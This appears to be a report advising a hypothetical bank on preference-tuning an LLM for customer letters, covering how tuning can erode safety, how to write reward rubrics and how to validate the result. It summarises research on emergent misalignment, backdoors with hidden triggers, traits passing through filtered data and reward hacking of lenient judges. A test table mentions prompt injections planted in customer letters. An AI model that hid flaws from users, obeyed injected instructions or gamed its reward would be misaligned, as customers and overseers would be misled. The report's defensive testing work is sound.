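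Later work has examined which harmless training examples make a model less safe. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier research that selected harmless examples whose internal representations in the model resemble those of harmful ones, and found that training on them reduced safety. The paper's own method takes harmless tasks, rewords the instructions so that the model at first tends to refuse, and pairs them with ordinary helpful answers. It studies when this switch from refusing to complying carries over to harmful requests.

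The invented bank could create such data without noticing. A customer in hardship may mention suicide, a violent partner or a plan to hide money from creditors, and a cautious base model may refuse to draft a reply. If the raters always choose the helpful draft over the refusal, they train the model to comply in cases it used to refuse, even though many of their choices would be right individually. The bank can easily find these pairs by running the base model on all 5,000 letters and listing the ones it refuses.

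Fine-tuning may weaken more than a model's refusals. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) lists, among other follow-up studies, one on how benign fine-tuning can break contextual privacy (a model's sense of which information belongs in which setting) and one on how its safety effects vary across languages. Both matter to a bank whose letters mention illness and divorce and whose customers don't all write in English.

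Losing refusals is less dangerous in a model that only drafts letters than in a public chatbot, because the model is unlikely to be asked for bomb-making instructions. But the customer's letter is part of the prompt, and a dishonest customer can include an instruction to confirm that the bank has cancelled the debt. Refusal tests are also an easy way to detect that training has changed behaviour outside the task.

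### Preference tuning can do the same

Qi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their percentages don't transfer directly to preference tuning. There is, however, evidence from DPO itself.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where the lost probability goes when DPO makes the chosen reply less probable and the rejected one falls further, the problem described earlier. In the simplest experiments, they trained small open models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to as low as 0.44, and words such as "yes" and "Yeah" became more probable. "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so pushing down "Never" also pushed down "No".

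The same thing happened with refusals. The team used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most such prompts, so in many pairs both the preferred and the rejected response would have been refusals. Training against the rejected refusal made refusals in general less likely.

Razin and colleagues also devised a score for finding the pairs responsible. As a language model reads a reply, it produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, at each token. Let $a$ be the sum of these lists over the chosen reply and $b$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

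$$\mathrm{CHES}=a\cdot b-a\cdot a$$

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A higher score means that the model represents the two replies more similarly. With invented lists of only two numbers, let $a$ be (2, 0). A very different rejected reply with $b$ = (0, 2) scores 0 − 4 = −4, and a similar one with $b$ = (2, 1) scores 4 − 4 = 0. Removing the high-scoring pairs before training prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

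To teach the model that every letter must list all forms of relief, the invented bank could use pairs of drafts that are identical except that one is missing a paragraph. A validator would like such a pair because it shows exactly what the rater preferred, but it may get a high CHES score and train badly. The bank should probably test both near-identical pairs and pairs that differ more on a small scale before its raters label thousands.

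### Emergent misalignment

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to coding, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and suggestions of dangerous acts to a bored user.

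In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same code did not produce the broader misalignment. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from a user, as well as how to write the flaw.

Researchers at OpenAI supported this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters and grew when they trained the model on bad advice. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is much closer to preference tuning than Betley's supervised method, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. There is less evidence on whether DPO can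 produce it.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on risky financial advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*).

The invented bank's data set is about the size of Betley's, and its raters sometimes prefer draft B, which leaves out the most expensive form of relief. Like the insecure code, draft B omits something the reader would want to know. But the omission is much milder, it affects only some of the pairs, and most of the other chosen letters are presumably honest and kind. No experiment described here shows that such a mixture causes broad misalignment. Betley's result is still a reason to test for it, and a further reason to correct labels that reward concealment.

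### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A bank that reads its preference pairs and removes the ones it dislikes may still train an unwanted trait into the model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed how this can happen in *Subliminal Learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before training.

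Misalignment also spread this way. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote the numbers, and the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave some misaligned answers.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the signal lies in small statistical habits and not in meaning. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the outputs of one moves the other towards it in general, whatever the outputs are about. According to its title, a 2026 follow-up that *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* lists found that capabilities and backdoors can pass in this way. (A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular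 trigger.)

In these supervised experiments, the student copied whole outputs. In preference tuning, the rejected reply usually comes from the same model as the chosen one, so habits the two replies share may partly cancel out. A human label also carries little information compared with a page of text. The risk is probably greatest when the bank reuses an old tuned model. If last year's version writes the example letters for this year's supervised fine-tuning, and both versions start from the same base, a fault in the old version could return even if the letters look good. The bank can avoid this by having the untouched base model or a model from a different family write the examples.

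### What helps

The simplest remedy is to add safety examples to the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama models became much safer when safety examples made up about 3% of the fine-tuning data, but that too many made the models refuse harmless requests. At the invented bank, 3% would be about 150 pairs. Because the bank uses DPO, each pair should contain a good refusal and a reply that wrongly complies. Pairing two refusals of different quality could bring back the problem that Razin and colleagues found.

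An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that the bank trains while leaving the original ones frozen. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA, the most common type of adapter, kept more of their other abilities than fully trained models but learned less. Even a small adapter can change behaviour substantially, since Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with one of the smallest possible rank. The clearest advantage of an adapter is that the bank can remove it and immediately restore the original model.

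A stronger KL penalty should limit unwanted changes to the model along with wanted ones, but it may not prevent them. In DPO, $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength, and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) treats it as the control on how far the model moves. Training applies the penalty only to the prompts in the data set, which at the invented bank are complaints and hardship letters, so it does not directly limit changes in how the model responds to other prompts. Razin and colleagues used DPO, which includes this penalty, and refusals still fell sharply. The bank should try several values of $\beta$ and measure the results.

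Researchers have proposed many other repairs. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) cites methods that select safer training data, restrict the directions in which parameters can move, or patch a tuned model with a single example. A bank that adopts one still has to test whether it works on its own model.

### Tests to run before and after tuning

The bank should run every test on the downloaded model before training it, to get a baseline. It should repeat the tests after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, with the same prompts, software and sampling settings, to find out which stage caused a change. If the download is a raw base model with no safety training, it refuses few requests to begin with, so the publisher's own chat version is a better comparison.

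| Test | What the bank runs | What should prompt an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A public refusal test, plus requests for help with fraud | The tuned model refuses fewer |
| Harmless requests | Ordinary letters that mention debt, illness or death | It refuses more |
| Cases for a person | Letters with threats of suicide or violence | It drafts a routine reply instead of passing the letter on |
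| Instructions hidden in letters | Letters telling the model to cancel a debt or reveal its prompt | It obeys |
| Completeness | Hardship letters for which staff have listed every available form of relief | It leaves out more of them |
| Privacy | Letters containing facts about health or relatives that the reply doesn't need | It repeats them |
| Languages and styles | The same cases in other languages and in plainer or less fluent English | The quality or content of the replies diverges |
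| Unrelated questions | Open questions about power, honesty and harm, each asked many times | Hostile or deceptive answers appear |
| General skills | Reading a statement, adding up arrears, working out a deadline | Accuracy falls |
| Chosen replies | The probability of chosen drafts in pairs held back from training | It falls along with that of the rejected drafts |

Two checks on the preference data should come before training. The first is to list the letters that the base model refuses but for which raters chose a helpful reply. The second is to compute the CHES score of each pair, which a developer can do from the downloaded parameters. With a hosted model that returns only text, the bank could still make the list but could not compute the scores.

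The bank should run the behavioural tests both with and without the prompt it will use in service, because a good system prompt can hide damage that reappears when somebody edits it. The bank should also ask each question several times, since a model that gives one very bad answer in twenty will usually pass a single trial. Collecting ten replies to each of a thousand prompts from two versions of the model produces 20,000 replies, which would cost about $20 in computing at the $0.001 a query that Katerenchuk and colleagues reported. Most of the cost is paying people to read a sample of the replies.

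None of these tests can rule out a backdoor. Betley and colleagues trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. The bank can reduce this risk by downloading the model from the publisher's own account, checking that the file is authentic, and controlling who can add pairs to the training data.

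## Who writes the reward rubric

The tests above can detect that tuning changed a model, but whether the change is an improvement depends on what the bank counts as a good letter. The invented bank defines this in its reward rubric, which its raters apply to every pair.

The rubric is a modelling assumption in the sense of SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies include assumptions and qualitative judgements there among the parts of a design that validators assess and document. They add that comparing the model's output with real outcomes helps to evaluate expert judgement where a design relies substantially on it. The invented bank would again be following the guidance by choice.

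Part of a rubric rests on factual claims that the bank can test. Suppose the rubric rewards short letters because customers find them clearer. The bank can send long and short versions to similar customers and ask a week later which forms of relief they remember. If readers of the short version remember fewer, the criterion rests on a false claim. Whether clarity should count for more than warmth is a value judgement that no survey can settle. For each criterion, the bank could record the factual claim behind it, a test of that claim, and the name of whoever made the value judgement.

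SR 26-2 does not mention reward rubrics. The agencies say sound governance includes naming the people responsible for key activities and addressing conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between developers and validators. They also welcome input from a model's users and questions from business managers about its assumptions. Neither the PRA's expectation of an accountable senior manager nor the NAIC's draft exhibits specify who writes the rubric, so a firm has to choose the author itself.

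### What a set of weights assumes

Suppose the bank's rubric scores each draft from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, tone and compliance, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A friendly letter that omits a required disclosure scores 9, 9 and 4, for a total of 4.5 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 7.5. A stiffer letter with every disclosure scores 6, 7 and 10, for a total of 3.0 + 1.4 + 3.0 = 7.4, so the friendly letter ranks higher despite the omission.

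Adding up the scores allows a pleasant letter to leave out a disclosure, though nobody at the bank decided that it may, because three extra points of helpfulness make up for five lost points of compliance. A plain "chosen" or "rejected" label then makes a win by 0.1 look the same as a win by 5.

Changing the weights is a weak remedy. If the bank raises compliance to 0.32 and shrinks the other two weights in proportion, the stiffer letter outscores the other by 7.47 to 7.40. But a letter scoring 10, 10 and 4 would still easily outscore the stiffer one. To ensure that a letter scoring 4 on compliance never outscores one scoring 10, compliance would need more than 62.5% of the total weight, and the rubric would then hardly distinguish a good lawful letter from a bad one.

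An absolute limit on the compliance score works better. The bank could rule that any draft scoring below 8 on compliance loses to any draft scoring 8 or more, whatever their totals, so the friendly letter would lose. If both drafts fall below the limit, the bank should discard the pair, because choosing either one would teach the model to omit something. If 30% of drafts failed, independently of one another, the bank would discard about 450 of the 5,000 pairs.

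A bank that used reinforcement learning would have a different problem if a limit set every failing letter's reward to zero. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Vanguard, explains the problem for GRPO, a common algorithm. The model writes several replies to one prompt and learns from how each reply's reward compares with the group's average, so it learns nothing from a prompt if all the rewards are equal. If each of eight replies has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. Setting every failing letter to zero would therefore waste much of the training on the hardest letters. Subtracting 10 points from a failing letter keeps it below every letter that passes and still ranks the failures against one another.

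Limits also increase the incentive to refuse. At the invented bank, the model refuses by passing a letter to staff without a draft. Suppose the rubric gives a refusal 1 for helpfulness, 5 for tone and 10 for compliance, for a weighted total of 4.5. A draft that passes the limit scores 7.4, and one that fails scores zero. Refusing then scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of passing is below 4.5 ÷ 7.4, or 61%, so training would push it to refuse some letters that it would usually get right. If the bank scored a needless refusal at 2 in total instead, this cutoff would drop to 27%.

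The bank can estimate how much staff time needless refusals take. Suppose a new limit sends another 5% of letters to staff, or 10,000 a year. At twenty minutes each, they would take about 3,300 hours, which is roughly what two people work in a year.

Better compliance and fewer refusals may be compatible. Digital Divide Data's *Reducing Risk and Strengthening Client Trust with DPO* describes a financial firm's assistant that refused too many valid questions. Compliance officers and financial analysts wrote a rubric covering regulatory adherence, clarity and tone, which Digital Divide Data used for direct preference optimization (DPO). Digital Divide Data reports 30% fewer needless refusals and 25% fewer compliance escalations within three months. This is weak evidence because the company sells this service, does not name the client and gives no starting rates.

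A limit also works only if it is enforced. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found LLM judges that chose a reply for its better explanation even after identifying that it missed a mandatory requirement. Other judges just counted how many criteria each reply met. The bank should therefore ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each limit and have ordinary code apply the answer. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses code to reject any rubric for grading financial research that gives half or more of the points to supporting steps instead of the results the user asked for.

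### Who could write it

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and collections staff | Know the letters and what customers misunderstand | May prefer letters that close cases quickly or cost the bank less | Own the model and its results |
| Compliance and legal | Know what a letter has to contain | Get blamed for breaches more than for unhelpful letters, so they lean towards caution | Answer to the board and to supervisors |
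| Data scientists | Know which criteria raters can apply and a model can learn | May prefer whatever is easy to measure | Answer for the training, seldom for the letters |
| Outside labellers | See thousands of drafts but may not know the bank's products | Gain from speed if the contract pays by the label | Answer only under the contract |
| An LLM | Has broad general knowledge but knows the bank's policies only if someone supplies them | Has no stake in the result but may repeat biases | None |
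| Customers or a debt charity | Know what it is like to receive such a letter | Want generous relief and need not consider its cost | Owe the bank nothing |

The business line has the most useful knowledge for writing the rubric, but also the most serious conflict of interest. A manager whose bonus depends on how much the bank collects in arrears gains a little whenever a customer doesn't hear about the most expensive form of relief. Giving brevity a heavy weight in the rubric is enough to cause that omission without an explicit instruction, and the manager may sincerely believe that customers prefer short letters. But excluding the complaints team would be a mistake, because lawyers and data scientists don't know which sentences make customers call in a panic. It is better to have the drafters disclose how the bank pays them and measures their performance, and to give someone else the power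 to object.

Compliance has the opposite bias, toward too many warnings. A compliance officer takes no personal risk by adding six warnings to every letter, even if customers stop reading after the second. Compliance should therefore control the limits but not the whole rubric.

### Experts and language models as authors

An LLM can write a rubric in seconds, so a bank will be tempted to let it. Much of the evidence on whether LLM-written rubrics are good enough comes from medicine, where OpenAI's HealthBench test provides physician-written rubrics for comparison. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria.

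In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. A judge assessed each reply against criteria written for that prompt, with labels such as "essential" and "optional". In the main experiment, the best version of this method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. In a second experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different sources of reward and tested the results on 1,000 other prompts.

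| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by an LLM that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by human experts | 34.8% |
| Rubric by an LLM that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two rows are effectively tied. LLM-written rubrics did well when the LLM had a good answer to work from, and scored about four points lower when it did not. The invented bank could copy this by having its best complaints handlers write example replies to a few hundred letters, then asking an LLM to turn each reply into criteria.

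Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing the importance labels made little difference (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). A judge that weighed the criteria itself did better than a fixed weighted sum, which they consider more interpretable but sometimes brittle. However, a validator can find the 7.5 against 7.4 problem only if someone has written down the weights. For letters to people in financial distress, explicit weights are probably worth a slightly worse score.

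They also found that one generic rubric for all prompts did worse than a separate rubric for each. But writing separate rubrics by hand takes a lot of work. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, with a median of 16 for each finance task. At that rate, the invented bank would need 80,000 criteria for 5,000 letters. It could instead write one set of criteria for all letters and add more for each of perhaps twenty kinds, such as letters about job loss, bereavement or a disputed fee.

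Expert rubrics matter even more when the worse reply looks better. In many of the 1,147 pairs of replies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the rejected reply was longer, better formatted or more confident than the good one. The judge DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with human preferences 39% of the time without a rubric, 58% with a rubric it had written itself, and 85% with a human one. Across the seven models compared, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own. On safety questions, it was 25% to 39% for systems that wrote their own rubrics and about 90% with human rubrics.

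In one example, which could have come from a bank, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards a reply that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric rewards a calculation, so a reply that assumes 3% scores higher. A hardship letter that doesn't mention the customer's income creates the same problem, because an LLM-written rubric might reward a detailed repayment plan based on an invented salary.

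Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested more directly whether an LLM's rubric is a good target. They took replies to 105 health questions and had a model edit each one until it met every criterion in a rubric written by an LLM. Then they checked the edited replies against a rubric written by physicians. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the best of the three models that wrote rubrics, the replies gained only 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. With the other two, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. But when the team edited replies to fail the LLM's criteria, the replies lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. The team did not train a model, but the results suggest that a bank could use an LLM's rubric to detect worsening letters and should hesitate to train on it.

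The likely reason is missing criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics captured some of the general intent of human ones but missed the fine-grained clinical criteria, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases where a defective reply earns full reward because the rubric never checks for the defect. At the bank, a rubric with no line about the right to complain to an ombudsman would let a reply that omits this right earn full reward.

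Automatic methods for writing rubrics are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good replies from bad, and adds or removes criteria. Its rubrics agreed with expert scoring 9% better than those from the best competing method. In Lee and colleagues' method, experts write general guidance once, then one model writes the criteria for each question and a model from another family checks them. In a blind comparison on 45 questions, three in-house analysts each preferred these rubrics to the experts' own. But financial research has many facts a model can look up, and the team did not test the rubrics as training rewards. They keep expert guidance because no public standard fits every institution's compliance rules, data and definitions of risk, which is a reason that applies to any bank.

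Scoring is cheap, so expert time is the scarce resource. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judging for a small training run that used expert-curated criteria and raised the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten versions on the same 81 prompts they used to report it.

Bansal and colleagues built a reward rubric from a few hours of expert time. Experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training a model to rewrite search questions, the researchers checked that a judge using the criteria agreed with held-back expert labels. Searches using the rewritten questions returned a right answer in the top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the original questions. The data were public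 general-knowledge questions, not questions from Vanguard's customers. The researchers also warn that a small panel's blind spots will carry over into the reward, and that agreement with the panel is not evidence of fairness.

Zhang's annotators worked in the opposite order and wrote their criteria before seeing any replies, to avoid tailoring them to a favourite reply. The invented bank can combine the two methods. Its drafters could first write criteria from the customers' letters alone, then grade 100 pairs of drafts, giving reasons, and note any reasons missing from the criteria.

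### A workable division of the work

At the hypothetical bank, two experienced complaints handlers and an adviser from a debt charity draft the criteria and the weights. A data scientist tests whether raters can apply each criterion consistently, and an LLM can suggest criteria they forgot. Compliance and legal write the absolute limits separately and cite the law or policy behind each one.

The head of complaints, who owns the model, approves and signs the whole rubric. The signature shows who is accountable for how the rubric weighs helpfulness against compliance, which a committee's minutes rarely make clear. Compliance can veto any rubric that would let a draft break the law. The debt adviser has no veto but can send a dispute to the bank's risk committee, which has to reply in writing. Without some such right, an outside adviser has little influence.

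When compliance proposes a limit that goes beyond the law, the data scientist should apply it to 300 recent letters and count how many acceptable drafts it would reject. The head of complaints can then accept the limit or appeal the veto. Disclosures that the law requires are not negotiable.

The head of complaints is also responsible for later changes, and any change to a weight or limit needs the same approvals as the original. Otherwise, a developer who finds that the model trains better with a compliance weight of 0.25 could change the bank's policy without approval.

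The validator should not help write the rubric. Effective challenge depends on independence, and a validator who chose the weight on brevity would have to report their own mistake if that weight proved wrong. But validators who are kept away until the end might find a fault only after raters have labelled 5,000 pairs, wasting that work. The validator can read the draft rubric before labelling starts, object to it, and explain what evidence would convince them, while leaving the choice of criteria and weights to others.

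A small bank may not have enough people for all this. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised. A lending manager who understands hardship policy and has no stake in the complaints team's results could validate the rubric with technical help. The bank still needs at least one person who had no part in writing the rubric and can stop its use.

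### When raters disagree

Even a good rubric leaves room for disagreement, and the bank needs to know how much there is. Suppose two raters at the invented bank label the same pairs and agree on 80%. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the part that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random but picked the first draft as often as they do now. If each picks the first draft 60% of the time, they would both pick the first by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both pick the second in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. So $p_e$ is 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

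Two raters can agree 80% of the time and still do no better than chance. If both picked the draft shown first 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa would be slightly negative. The bank should put the drafts in random order and find out why any rater picks the first one so often.

A kappa of 0.58 is ordinary for expert work. When two of Akyürek and colleagues' experts judged whether replies met each criterion, their average kappa was 0.589, and three LLM judges had kappas between 0.535 and 0.605 with the experts. The experts agreed more readily about the rubrics themselves, and a second expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But that figure is not corrected for chance, and accepting a colleague's criterion is easier than writing the same one independently.

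The bank's response to the 20% of pairs on which raters disagree should depend on why they disagree. If every pair has a right answer and raters make random, independent mistakes, 80% agreement implies that each rater is wrong about 11% of the time. One rater would mislabel about 560 of the 5,000 pairs. A majority vote of three would reduce that to about 180, so extra raters would be worth paying for.

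Voting doesn't help when raters disagree about values. Suppose three complaints handlers prefer the short letter that leaves out the most expensive form of relief, and two lawyers prefer the complete one. The short letter wins every vote, and the data set records a consensus that never existed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority votes can under-represent social groups. It also cites work that treats the method of combining preferences as an ethical choice in itself. Whoever chose three handlers and two lawyers at the bank made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

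Some labels don't reflect a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that standard methods assume each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth. A tired rater comparing two nearly identical letters will still click on one. Raters should have a "no real difference" button so that the bank can leave those pairs out of the training data.

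The bank can separate these cases by giving the same raters 200 of their old pairs a few weeks later, without the earlier labels. If a rater often reverses her own choices, the cause is probably carelessness, a vague criterion or a lack of any preference. If raters repeat their choices and the split follows their jobs or backgrounds, the dispute is about values, and the head of complaints should decide it and add a rule to the rubric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater's labels can also drift over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

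Published estimates of label noise often can't distinguish mistakes from disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in public preference data sets anywhere from minor to nearly 50%, the rate that random labeling would produce, and notes that people disagree more over complex or ambiguous prompts. Hardship letters are often both, so a program that deletes every contested label from the bank's data might delete the lawyers' objections along with the mistakes.

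### Public input and published specifications

AI developers face the same question of who writes the rules, on a larger scale, and some have asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting list and another on its own principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the publicly guided model showed less social bias than the other and did about as well on language and mathematics. A bank could use the same method, although a rubric for hardship letters would be more specific than general principles for a chatbot. The bank might ask 200 customers who have been through hardship to vote on statements such as "Tell me every option, even if the letter is longer."

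Developers also publish the standards they train towards. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024, and both have since been revised. Anthropic's first version was a list of principles that a model used to choose between two replies, much as an LLM judge applies a rubric. OpenAI's first version separated rules that no user could override from defaults that users could change. Neither document assigned numerical weights, so an outsider could see what the company valued but could not calculate which of two replies would be preferred.

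A bank could publish its absolute limits and its order of priorities in the same way and share the weights only with its validators and examiners. A customer who knows that the bank has promised to list every form of relief can notice when a letter doesn't, which is otherwise very hard from the outside. The bank's lawyers may still object that a customer could quote the document against it.

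## Independent validation of the preference data, the reward and the tuned model

Validation has to establish whether the preference pairs, the reward and the tuned model meet the bank's rubric for letters, and whether the rubric sets the right criteria. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), published by the trade publication Risk.net a few days before SR 26-2 appeared, covered banks' validation of language models. According to the site's *Risk Management* page, only two of the 13 banks Risk.net canvassed, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, put language models through model validation by default. The others decided according to the level of risk.

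### What independence means

SR 11-7, which the OCC (2011) also issued, says that validation should generally be done by people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in whether it is found valid. It treats independence as a way to get incentives right and tells banks to judge it by actions and outcomes, such as a record of models they changed after validation. Developers may run some of the tests if an independent person critically reviews the work and adds further tests.

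SR 26-2 has no general rule about who validates a model. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies put rigour ahead of organisational structure, so a bank could place its validator in the same department as the developers. But the agencies also warn about conflicts of interest, and a bank would struggle to defend a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date.

Both texts are mainly about the independence of people. That is largely sufficient for a credit score, because borrowers' defaults provide a test that nobody at the bank controls. But a completely independent validator of a tuned model can still use the developers' labels, judge and rubric, and will then probably reach the same conclusion they did.

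| What should be independent | What this means at the invented bank | What the bank may miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | The validator did not write the rubric, label pairs or train the model, and gains nothing from a launch | Faults that somebody has a reason to overlook |
| Data | Test letters come from other customers and a later month, and other raters label them | Memorised cases and the first raters' habits |
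| Measuring instrument | Experts, or a judge from another model family, assess the replies | Breaches that the training judge cannot detect |
| Rubric | Some readers assess letters without seeing the rubric | Anything the rubric forgot to mention |

### Checking the preference data

The validator at the invented bank first draws 300 of the 5,000 pairs at random. She then adds every pair from a few small, sensitive groups, such as letters that mention suicide or domestic violence. Only the random pairs support an estimate for the whole data set, so she reports results for the added pairs separately.

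People who took no part in the original labelling then relabel the sample, without seeing the old labels and with the drafts in random order. If they agree with the original label on 255 of the 300 pairs, the agreement rate is 85%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That rate alone is weak evidence of the labels' quality.

Suppose that in 36 of the 45 disagreements the original rater chose the draft that mentioned fewer forms of relief, and in the other nine the draft that mentioned more. If both groups of raters made random mistakes at the same rate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 samples. The original labels therefore contain a preference against mentioning relief that the new raters don't share. Neither the agreement rate nor Cohen's kappa would have revealed this preference. The bank should relabel every pair in which the drafts differ on relief,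 and the head of complaints should decide which group of raters was right.

Preference data can also contain too few examples of rare cases. If 1% of incoming letters come from bereaved families, a random collection of 5,000 pairs contains about 50 of them, and the validator's sample of 300 contains about three. In its 2011 text, the OCC tells banks to check that development data represent their own portfolio, especially when the data come from outside. But a data set can match the bank's incoming letters perfectly and still include too few of the kind where mistakes hurt customers most. The validator should also check that the drafts within pairs differ in the ways that matter. If both drafts in every pair mention the ombudsman, the model can't learn from the labels to mention it.

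It is hard to say whether 5,000 pairs are enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. The models they tested were small and are now old, so a bank shouldn't treat 2,000 as a fixed minimum. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 5,000 pairs to 50,000 would make the achievable improvement about 13% larger. In both experiments the labels came from a known standard, with at most random noise, so neither shows what happens when raters share a bias. Relabelling 300 pairs is probably a better use of money than buying 45,000 more.

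Before training starts, the validator also sets aside some pairs from customers and dates that are not in the training data, for what SR 26-2 would call out-of-sample and out-of-time testing. She should keep these pairs away from the developers, because if they try twenty settings and check each one against the same pairs, the best-scoring setting will partly reflect luck on those pairs.

### Checking the reward model or judge

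To measure accuracy, the validator counts how often the reward model or LLM judge agrees with experts' labels on held-back letters. She should do this separately for each kind of letter and each absolute limit, because a single overall figure can hide a serious weakness. If 50 of 1,000 letters breach a limit, and the judge catches 30 of them with no false alarms, it is correct on 98% of the letters but misses 40% of the breaches.

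*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared possible training judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical replies, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. The Qwen judge wrongly gave credit on 37.1% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 1.0%. Such leniency is especially harmful in a judge used for training, because the model can learn to get credit for criteria it has not met.

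The team also sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit but all three stronger models did not. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In another 35%, the judge inferred something the reply did not state, and in the rest it accepted something related but different. The most common error can occur with a criterion such as "gives the appeal deadline and explains how to appeal", because it has two parts. The invented bank can reduce this error by asking about each part separately.

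Calibration means the scores match real probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a draft that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The validator can take 100 held-back pairs with a gap of about one point and count how often experts prefer the higher-scoring draft. Any count from about 64 to 82 is consistent with 73%, while a count of 58 would mean the scores overstate the difference. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models because training on labels that recorded only the winner had left them miscalibrated. Poor calibration does little harm if the bank uses scores only to rank drafts during training, but it matters a lot if a score decides which drafts senior staff see.

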